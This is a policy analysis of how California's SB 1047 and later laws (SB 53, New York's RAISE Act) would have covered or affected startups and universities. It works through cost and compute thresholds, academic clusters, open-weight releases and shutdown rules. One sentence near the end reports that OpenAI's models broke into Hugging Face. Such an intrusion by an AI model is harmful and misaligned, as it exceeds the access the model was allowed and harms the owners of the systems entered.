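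A startup that spends $1 million on a training run gets about 10^24 FLOP at the reference price. If its budget stays the same and each dollar buys 1.7 times as much compute every year, it will pass 10^26 FLOP after almost nine years. SB 1047 still would not have covered it, because the run would cost only $1 million. If its budget also grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, it will be spending $100 million on a run after a little over five years. The bill would then have covered it, though few people would still call it a small startup.

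Andreessen Horowitz's figures do not show how many startups would follow the second path. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP costs about $100,000 at the reference price, so the rising number of such models is weak evidence of how many companies can spend a thousand times more. The number of covered models could also have risen faster than the number of covered companies, since one company can train several models.

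More recent data confirm that budgets at leading AI companies have grown quickly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 was about 90 times its average rate in 2023, though much of that pays for serving customers and running experiments. The largest known training runs have grown far more slowly. The largest that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 used only slightly more compute than Grok-3 had in February 2025, whereas growth of 4.1 times a year would have meant a sevenfold increase. OpenAI and Google may have trained larger models without publishing the figures, but public data do not show the rapid growth that the firm expected would bring startups under the bill.

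Inflation would have raised the cost floor further. The bill would have adjusted it every year from 1 January 2026 in line with California's consumer price index, to the nearest $100. At 3 percent inflation, five adjustments by 2030 would have raised the $100 million floor to about $116 million and the $10 million floor to about $11.6 million. The index measures what households pay for things such as rent and food, so the floor would have risen even while computing became cheaper. It could have fallen only if consumer prices fell over a whole year.

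The indexing clause first appeared on 5 June, together with the $100 million floor. It applied only to the definition of a covered model. In August the drafters added the $10 million figure to the definition of a covered model derivative without a similar clause, so the two $10 million figures would have diverged after 2026. The gap would not have imposed duties on startups, because a company's status as a developer depended on the indexed figure.

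### What a later legislature could have done

The Legislature could have changed the cost thresholds at any time by passing another bill, as it can with any ordinary state law. Supporters sometimes described the thresholds as permanent. The Future of Life Institute wrote that there would "always" be minimum costs of $100 million and $10 million, and Calvin wrote that smaller fine-tuning runs would "never" produce obligations under the bill. Both were right to the extent that no agency could lower the figures.

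The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the cost floor "may need to be updated through legislative action" if the cost of training with 10^26 FLOP fell below $100 million and such models proved broadly capable of causing critical harms. A startup therefore had some reason to expect legislators to try to lower it.

That pressure could have arisen in 2026, when Anthropic trained most of its Claude models, including some of the most advanced, with less than 10^26 FLOP. If the state had considered these models dangerous, the agency could have lowered the compute threshold under SB 1047. But at the reference price, each model would have cost less than $100 million to train, so the bill still would not have covered it. Only the Legislature could have changed that, and it would have had to decide openly how far to extend the law to cheaper models.

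The possibility that legislators would later lower the thresholds is a weak objection to SB 1047 in particular. They could pass a law covering cheaper models with or without SB 1047, and startups could oppose that law at the time. An agency's power to cover cheaper models without another vote would have been a better reason to oppose the bill, but by August the cost floors had removed that power over anyone spending less than $10 million.

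Under SB 53, the law that followed in 2025, only the Legislature can change the definitions. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis from shortly before Newsom signed the bill, lists removing that power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The state's Department of Technology must instead review the evidence each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether to update the definitions. These include the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer, so the department can propose changes to both the compute threshold and the revenue limit.

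Falling computing prices could nevertheless bring small companies under SB 53 more easily than under the final version of SB 1047, because SB 53 has no minimum training cost. If the price of 10^26 FLOP fell to $3 million, a startup that trained a general-purpose model with slightly more computing than that would become a frontier developer without any change to the law. Its low revenue would limit it to the lighter duties.

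## Universities and academic researchers

SB 1047 had no exemption for academic research, and several well-known academics warned that it would damage their field. Most of them worried about losing access to other developers' models, and few argued that universities themselves would have to comply with the bill.

### What academics said

In an August 2024 article, Fei-Fei Li predicted a "death knell" for academic AI, because computer science students study open-weight models and programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might later shut down. She was more cautious about whether the bill would cover academics directly, writing that "academia would fall under SB-1047's regulation" if the country rebalanced its investment between private and public AI.

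The July text covered only models that both used a certain amount of computing power and cost more than $100 million to train, so a university would have had to use more than $100 million of computing power on a single model. Li, however, described the bill as regulating models that used a certain amount of computing power "or cost $100 million to train". She also had a commercial interest in the subject. Her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Fortune (2024).

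Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, answered Fei-Fei Li in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*. He correctly pointed out that she had not made clear how far the size thresholds narrowed the bill, and that the shutdown requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control.

Professors, graduate students and other researchers at seven University of California (UC) campuses signed a statement against the bill, as did postdocs and graduate students at Stanford and the University of Southern California. The California Chamber of Commerce, which also opposed the bill, summarised the statement on its news service (CalChamber, 2024). The signers expected the bill to harm research by reducing open releases, and complained of "the insufficiency of near-term carve outs for open-weight models". They also considered AI risk forecasting unscientific. The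 summary includes no objection that the bill would impose duties on universities.

Organisations that spoke up for academic users made similar arguments. The AI Alliance, a group of technology developers and users that includes universities, predicted in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the bill would "lower access to the field's cutting edge". It said this contradicted the bill's stated aim of making AI accessible to academic researchers and startups. Mozilla (2024), which supported the bill's goals but wanted changes to protect open source, told Wiener that open models reduced barriers for academic institutions.

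Other academics supported the bill. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Bengio (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, later argued in Fortune that the bill would encourage research into AI safety. Dozens of professors, postdocs and students, more than twenty of them at UC Berkeley, signed a longer letter to Newsom, *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that many of them worked with open-weight models every day and that such models helped certain kinds of research. They accepted that the bill might make developers think harder before releasing a model, but said "this would not be a bad thing". The two groups partly agreed about what might happen to open releases, but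 disagreed about whether the loss was worth it.

### Was a university a "person"?

Only a "person" could be a developer under SB 1047. The final text from the California Legislature defined the term to cover individuals, partnerships, joint ventures, companies, corporations, associations, several similar bodies, and "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert".

Stanford was clearly a person under this definition because it is a private, nongovernmental institution, and its charitable status made no difference. The bill also did not exempt models built only for research. If Stanford had trained a model above both thresholds, it would have had a developer's duties even if it never meant to release the model. The bill allowed "reasonable evaluation" of the finished model before the main risk assessment, but Stanford would have had to complete the assessment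 before using the model to design drugs.

The University of California (UC) was probably not a "person" as SB 1047 defined the term. The word "other" in the definition's phrase "any other nongovernmental organization" implies that everything earlier in the list is nongovernmental too, and UC is part of the state. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) describes it as one of California's three public higher education segments and the primary state-supported academic agency for research. According to AGORA, SB 1047 applied mainly to the private sector rather than to government.

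Someone could argue that the bill did cover the University of California (UC). California's constitution puts UC under a corporation, the Regents of the University of California, and the bill's definition of "person" includes corporations. The word "nongovernmental" could be read as describing only the catch-all at the end of that definition. The bill also mentions UC by name elsewhere but never exempts it from the developer's duties.

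Even if UC was exempt, the definition still included individuals, and so its researchers. A court would most likely have treated a training run by university staff, done on university equipment as part of their jobs, as the university's own, so any exemption for UC would have applied. A professor who rented the computing power privately would not have had that protection.

Private universities were outside the bill only because their models were too small. The University of California's models were also too small, so the uncertainty about whether the bill applied to it was mostly theoretical.

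### How far universities were from the thresholds

In March 2024, Princeton University's *AI at Princeton* (2024) described a new cluster of 300 Nvidia H100 chips, a large one for a single university at the time. With a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s for each chip and 40 percent utilisation, the cluster performs

300 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.2×10^17 FLOP/s

If every researcher at Princeton had given up the university's cluster for a year so that it could train one model, the training run would have used 3.8×10^24 FLOP, less than 4 percent of the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At that speed, the cluster would have needed about 26 years to reach the threshold.

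Academic fine-tuning was even further from being covered. A laboratory that fine-tuned a covered model on 64 H100s for a week would have used about 1.5×10^22 FLOP (64 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 utilization × 604,800 seconds), or 0.05 percent of the fine-tuning threshold, at a cost of about $21,500.

Claims that the bill covered academic researchers in 2024 were wrong. The similar-performance clause might eventually have covered a much cheaper university model, but the drafters deleted that clause in June, two months before Li's article appeared.

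Academic computing has grown quickly since then. Harvard's Kempner Institute expanded its cluster in 2026 to 1,144 chips of several types, with a theoretical peak of 1.8×10^18 FLOP/s, according to its *Kempner AI Cluster*. The University of Texas at Austin has much more computing power, and its *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* (2025) claims that the university has the most AI computing power in academia. Most of it belongs to Horizon, a supercomputer that the National Science Foundation funds at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). Horizon's 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips were operational by July 2026, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026). TACC's *Horizon User Guide* gives their combined speed as 2×10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

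The Harvard and Texas figures appear to be based on chips skipping half of the calculations, which ordinary training does not allow, so the table shows half of each figure.

| Cluster | Chips | Ordinary 16-bit peak | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, 2024 | 300 | 3×10^17 FLOP/s | 26 years |
| Harvard (Kempner), 2026 | 1,144 | 9×10^17 FLOP/s | 9 years |
| Horizon, 2026 | 4,000 | 10^19 FLOP/s | 290 days |

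An academic machine can now pass the compute threshold in less than a year, which was impossible in 2024. With 8-bit arithmetic, Horizon could do it in about five months. But one project would need the whole machine for that time, and TACC serves researchers across the country. More than 125,000 academics and students have used its systems since 2001.

Horizon would need about 28 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. That would exceed the bill's $100 million cost floor only if the average cloud price of such a chip were above about $3.60 an hour, or $7.20 in 8-bit arithmetic. A private university with a similar machine might therefore have passed the compute threshold and still been outside SB 1047.

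No university has trained any of the models publicly known to have used more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. The answer for 2024 still holds in 2026, but it now depends more on how universities share their largest machines than on how powerful those machines are.

### The rule for computing clusters

A university could also have had duties as the operator of a computing cluster, even if it never trained a large model. SB 1047 defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that could train AI, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that capacity would take about 100,000 H100 chips running at their ordinary 16-bit speed, and Princeton's cluster had 0.3 percent of that number.

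The definition did not specify the type of arithmetic, however, and chips run much faster with less precise numbers. An H100's advertised 8-bit peak is about 4×10^15 operations per second, which would lower the number of chips needed to reach the limit to 25,000. TACC gives Horizon's speed in 4-bit arithmetic as 8×10^19 FLOP/s, or 80 percent of the limit, so about 5,000 chips of the same kind would reach it. If low-precision arithmetic counts, the cluster rule was the part of SB 1047 most likely to apply to a university first.

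The duties were much lighter than a developer's. They applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator then had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and why it wanted the computing power;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's computing.

Ordinary academic projects would not have triggered the duties of computing cluster operators, because they use a tiny fraction of the computing that a covered model needs. For larger projects, the bill did not say whether a professor using the university's own cluster was a "customer". An operator also had to be a "person", and it was unclear whether UC was one. An operator's first violation carried a penalty of up to $50,000.

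### Joint work with a large company

A university that could not afford to train a covered model might still help a company build one. SB 1047 defined the developer as whoever "performs the initial training" of the model. If Stanford researchers had designed a model and a company had trained it with 2×10^26 FLOP on its own chips, the company would have been the developer, not Stanford.

If Stanford's engineers had trained the model together with the company's, the Attorney General could have argued that the two were one developer and that Stanford shared the company's duties. The bill's definition of a person included joint ventures and groups "acting in concert". Stanford would have faced more risk if the company had donated $200 million of cloud credits and Stanford had trained the model alone. Stanford would then have been the developer, because the bill counted donated computing at its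 market price.

A company that partnered with UC would still have been a "person" under the bill and would have kept its duties for any model it trained. It is less clear what would have happened if the company had paid UC to do all the training. If UC was not a person, the model might have had no developer, unless a court found that the company had in effect performed the training.

Some academics also advise AI companies without pay. SB 1047 would have imposed no duty on them, but its whistleblower section counted unpaid advisers as employees if they helped assess or manage the risk of critical harm. A company therefore could not have retaliated against a professor who was such an adviser for taking concerns to the Attorney General.

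### CalCompute

The bill also offered academics a proposed public computing cluster, CalCompute. In mid-2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as part of the state's Department of Technology. The final text moved the planning to the Government Operations Agency, where a 14-member consortium would draw up a framework. Its members would come from universities, national laboratories, labour organisations and public interest groups, among others. The consortium would have to make "reasonable efforts" to establish the cluster within the University of California, which could accept private donations for it.

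This partly addressed Li's complaint that universities lacked computing power, but the plan still needed funding and did not specify the cluster's size.

CalCompute could in theory have made Li's prediction about coverage come true. If the state had built a cluster large enough to train a covered model and let Stanford use it to train one, Stanford would have been a developer. But that would have meant giving one project more than $100 million of computing power, and the state would more likely have divided the cluster's time among hundreds of smaller projects.

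After the veto, SB 53 revived the plan in 2025, again aiming to place the cluster within UC. The text published by Counsel Stack requires the framework by 1 January 2027. The State of California's official listing, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed no report filed as of August 2026.

### New York's exemption for universities

New York expressly exempted universities. Under the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, accredited colleges and universities were not "large developers" to the extent that they were engaged in academic research. Governor Hochul signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Under the new wording, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities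 "in New York state" to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. The bill also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

The amended act copies SB 1047's definition of a person almost word for word, so without the exemption New York would have had the same uncertainty about whether its public universities were covered. The exemption applies to both public and private universities, and will still apply as academic computing grows. Columbia University would not have to estimate its FLOP or track cloud prices to know that a research model was outside the law, whereas Stanford under SB 1047 would have had to check both thresholds for any very large run.

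The exemption would not protect a university that trained a model to sell, or a startup that a professor founded to commercialise one. As worded, it also leaves out universities in other states, even though the act applies to models that operate in New York.

An exemption for universities can also create a loophole if a company lets a university train a model and then takes over the model. An earlier New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act addressed this by treating anyone who acquired full rights to a frontier model as its large developer. The amended act has no such rule.

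California's current law, SB 53, has no academic exemption either, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out. Its revenue test wouldn't help a rich private university. Stanford, for example, has annual revenue in the billions of dollars, so if it trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would probably have the same main duties under SB 53 as Google.

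## Effects on startups and researchers the bill did not cover

Many critics accepted that startups and universities were below SB 1047's thresholds but argued that the bill would hurt them anyway. Engine (2024), a nonprofit that lobbies for startups, agreed with Wiener that only "a very small handful" of developers would have had duties at the time. It objected that startups build on other companies' models and benefit when those companies compete on price and quality.

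*A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published by Understanding AI in July 2024, makes the strongest version of this argument. Many startups cannot afford to train a large model, so they download one, such as Meta's Llama. Llama 3.1 405B was below the bill's compute threshold, but its successor might not be. Meta would then be responsible for modified copies it could not control, including copies whose safeguards someone had removed. Since Meta gives the weights away, its lawyers might tell it to keep the next model private. Startups could then lose access to the best free model available, even though the bill placed no duties on them.

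### Cloud customers, contractors and prices

SB 1047 would also have directly affected some companies it did not cover, though in minor ways. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, log their IP addresses and access times, and repeat the checks if a customer used that much again.

Because fine-tuning could also create a covered model, the checks arguably began at 3×10^25 FLOP. That much computation would take a year on 2,400 H100 chips, or 24 years for a startup renting 100 of them.

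The bill did not say whether to add up a customer's use over time, or whether to count computing used to run a product rather than train a model, so a cautious operator might have asked every customer for the same details. Cloud companies already collect most of them, including names, email addresses and means of payment. The August amendments let operators ask companies for corporate contact details instead of information about a particular employee.

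Under the California Legislature's 3 July text, a small company working for a covered developer had some duties too. Contractors and subcontractors could not stop employees from reporting serious risks to the state, or punish them for it, even if the risk came from an uncovered model. They also had to tell staff about their rights, run an anonymous reporting process, and give monthly updates to anyone who made a complaint. A five-person firm that tested models for security flaws would have struggled to keep a complaint anonymous.

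In August the drafters made the developer alone responsible for the notices and the reporting process, and required it to open the process to its contractors' employees. Contractors still could not silence or punish whistleblowers. Mowshowitz called the remaining whistleblower rules a "tiny exception" to the bill's focus on covered developers in a post on thezvi. Local News Matters reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the whistleblower rules in their long letters to lawmakers. Lofgren supported the rules.

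The July text also would have required covered developers and cluster operators to publish uniform prices for a given quality and quantity of access. This might have stopped a supplier from giving a startup's larger rival a better deal on the same purchase. But it might also have ended free cloud credits for startups, because the exception for free and discounted computing covered only public bodies, academic institutions and noncommercial research. The August amendments removed the whole rule.

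Wiener did not discuss any of these three provisions in his letters to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz or to Lofgren. The critics he was answering had focused on liability, shutdowns and open models.

### Would developers have withheld open models?

Both the July and final texts banned a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or its derivatives would cause a critical harm. The responsibility for derivatives was a greater burden on open releases, because a developer that has published a model's weights can't watch for misuse or cut off a customer, as a company that sells access to a closed model can.

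Startups depended on open-weight releases such as Llama 3. By May 2024, developers had uploaded more than 600 modified versions of Llama 3 to the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to the AI Alliance. Researchers who study how models work internally had even fewer alternatives, because they need access to the weights.

Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI compared the developer of an open model to the maker of a word processor, who cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison exaggerates what the bill required, because the bill did not ask for a guarantee and a ransom note would not count as a critical harm. Understanding AI raised a harder problem: the bill did not make clear whether a developer could justify a model's risks by pointing to its benefits. For example, a model that helps criminals attack computer networks may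 help defenders even more.

Meta told Wiener in June 2024 that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta knew better than anyone whether it would stop publishing its models, but it also had a reason to exaggerate, because the bill would probably have covered its future models.

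Wiener replied to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July that the bill protected open source, citing the limits on the shutdown requirement, an advisory committee and a seat for the open-source community on the state board. None of these reduced a developer's responsibility for derivatives. He argued more convincingly that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer for negligence, whatever the developer's size. If so, the bill added less legal risk to publishing model weights than critics suggested.

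Andreessen Horowitz answered that existing liability was limited, because contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely economic losses. Such contracts offer developers little protection against claims over critical harms, which mostly involve deaths or damaged property. The victims would also often have no contract with the developer.

Lofgren's letter of 7 August made two arguments about open models, one about liability for misuse by others and one about "kill switches". Wiener replied four days later and corrected her on kill switches. He did not answer the liability argument, which was the main reason she expected developers to stop releasing open models.

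As evidence, Lofgren noted that Meta had recently decided not to release an advanced model in Europe, which she attributed to the European Union's precautionary rules. This shows that a large developer may withhold a model because of regulation, but not that SB 1047's duties would have had the same effect. She also cited a federal report from July 2024 that advised the government to monitor open models rather than restrict them.

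The August amendments reduced the legal risk by limiting civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threat. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would also consider, among other things, how its safety protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The bill capped civil penalties but not damages.

Suppose Meta had trained a covered model for $120 million and saw a one-in-a-thousand chance that publishing it would lead to a $1 billion judgment. The expected cost would be $1 million, less than 1 percent of the training cost, so publishing might still have made sense on financial grounds alone. But nobody could estimate that chance confidently, and a company that gives a model away has no sales revenue from it to offset the risk.

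The amendments did not end the dispute. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to members of Congress from one of the bill's sponsors, Gandhi called it inaccurate to say the bill would slow open-source innovation and pointed out that responsibility moved to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Gandhi left out the compute threshold, and the point did not address critics' concern about cheap modifications. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) quoted an expert who thought the final bill could slow or even stop open releases. While Newsom was considering his decision, the AI Alliance repeated its warning that the bill would limit startups' access to advanced models.

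Some supporters were willing to accept fewer open releases. Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped developers from releasing a model, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". He saw blocking a dangerous enough model as a benefit, but a startup would have lost access to any blocked model, whether or not it was dangerous.

How much startups would have lost depends on how good the remaining open models would have been. Understanding AI raised the concern that the best models would be closed and the open ones much weaker. Sam McCandlish's account of Anthropic's 2026 models suggests that the gap need not have been large. If most of those models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as McCandlish wrote, a developer could have trained and published a model of similar quality without duties under SB 1047. Startups would then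 have lost, at most, the open models above both the bill's compute and cost thresholds.

### Shutdown orders

Andreessen Horowitz warned that startups might "suddenly lose access if the AG orders the developer to shut down a model". The Attorney General could not have done this alone. Under the July text, a court could order a shutdown or deletion only if the model had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

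The final text, as reproduced by AGORA, no longer mentioned orders to shut down or delete a model. It allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief", which could still include a shutdown, and it no longer required harm or an imminent threat first. In this respect, the August amendments gave startups less protection on paper. But judges usually consider the effects on other people before granting an injunction, and a shutdown that disabled hundreds of businesses would have needed a strong justification.

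If a developer had shut down a model, startups that paid to use it on the developer's servers would have lost access. Startups that had downloaded the weights could have kept using the model, because the developer did not control their copies.

Andreessen Horowitz disputed this last point. The July definition of a full shutdown included "a covered model" without limiting this to models the developer controlled. The firm was right about the wording, and Wiener was too confident when he told Lofgren that the bill was "clear". But the bill classed even an unmodified copy as a derivative, and the shutdown requirement applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled. The August text settled the matter by adding the same limit for covered models.

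Lofgren argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model its developer could switch off. Yet startups already build on such models when they pay to use a model on another company's servers. The bill would have given developers a legal reason to plan for a shutdown, and the August text would also have required them to consider whether one would disrupt critical infrastructure.

### Restrictions passed on by contract

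A covered developer might also have protected itself by imposing stricter terms on its customers, such as banning some kinds of fine-tuning or requiring detailed records. The final text required it to take reasonable care over safeguards for derivatives and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a derivative's actions back to it. The spring versions required developers to impose such terms, but the July and final texts left the terms to the developer and barred only those that shifted its liability.

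Mozilla noted that developers of open models already often attached legal or technical limits to them. SB 1047 might have made these limits stricter, but it never took effect, so nobody knows by how much. Wiener did not discuss this possibility in his letters.

### Investors and founders

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) told the Assembly on 6 August 2024 that more than 4,200 AI startups in California had raised $159 billion since 2020. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), Bay Area companies received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI startups in 2023. These figures indicate how much California could lose, but they do not measure how much of it the bill would have put at risk.

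A startup without a covered model would have had almost nothing to comply with. The association nevertheless argued that compliance costs would fall hardest on small teams and encourage them to leave the state. It also quoted a requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, but the drafters had relaxed that requirement and then removed it in June.

A law might still deter founders it does not cover if its scope is hard to understand. Chris Lengerich, the founder of Context Fund, told Bloomberg Law in June that he could not know how a judge and jury would view a developer's prediction of risk ten years later. The bill required such predictions only from covered developers, but a founder unsure about the thresholds could reasonably share the worry. Critics who told founders they could go to prison probably added to this uncertainty.

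Wiener answered that leaving California would be pointless, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the text contained no such condition, and that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders. The firm was right about the text, and the August amendments did not add the condition. The dispute mattered only to covered developers, because other companies had no duties under the bill.

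Neither side had direct evidence of how the bill would affect investment. Wiener pointed out that a predicted exodus of technology companies over California's 2018 privacy law never happened. That law did not regulate the release of AI models, so the comparison is loose. Andreessen Horowitz cited California's ninth place among the states for new technology businesses in 2023 and relocations by companies such as Tesla, but both predated SB 1047.

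Engine worried more specifically that the bill would discourage companies from developing models at all, leaving startups with fewer suppliers. But the bill might also have helped companies training models below the thresholds compete with their largest rivals, since they would have avoided costs that those rivals would have had to pay.

### What later laws can show

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Of the three laws, only SB 53 could have had a measurable effect so far.

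There appear to be no public reports of a startup or university losing access to a model because of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, reviews the law a year after it passed. Its summary mentions no harm to small developers and treats which companies to regulate as an open question for California. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, urged California to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

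This is only weak evidence about SB 1047, because SB 53 requires much less of developers. It does not require shutdown capabilities or annual audits, and no California law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). SB 53 therefore lacks the rule that critics thought would make Meta withhold its weights. The law's first eleven months are evidence against the claim that any regulation of the largest developers would quickly hurt startups, but they do not test Lofgren's argument about liability.

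Moses reports that in September 2026, Newsom told state agencies to prepare recommendations on kill switches and mandatory independent verification. Any resulting rules may provide a closer test of how such requirements affect startups and researchers.

If SB 1047 had become law, its effects would have been hard to separate from other changes in the industry. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told reporters in August 2024 that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year, according to Local News Matters. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese models took the lead anyway. If he had signed it, many people would probably have blamed the bill for China's lead.

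### "Covered by" and "affected by"

Anyone with the FLOP and cost figures for a startup's own training or fine-tuning could compare them with the text of SB 1047 to determine whether the bill covered the startup. The bill's effects on a startup would have come mostly through other companies, so predicting them required knowing which models the startup used, whether the bill covered those models, and how their developers would respond. If Meta had stopped publishing new versions of Llama, a company that fine-tuned Llama for $6,000 would not have become a developer under the bill, but it might have had to find another supplier.

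Engine, Lofgren, Understanding AI and Brooks of Stability AI generally distinguished between whom the bill covered and whom it would affect. Andreessen Horowitz did not, and cited the possible loss of access to a model as part of its case that the bill created new civil liability, although losing access would not make a startup liable. Mozilla wrote that the bill would "directly harm" researchers and small businesses, but most of the harm it described would have reached them through the developers of open models.

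Wiener also sometimes confused being covered by the bill with being affected by it. When Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz complained about liability for developers, he replied that the bill did not cover startups. That answered the claim that startups themselves would be liable, but not the concern that they would lose the models they used because of larger companies' liability.
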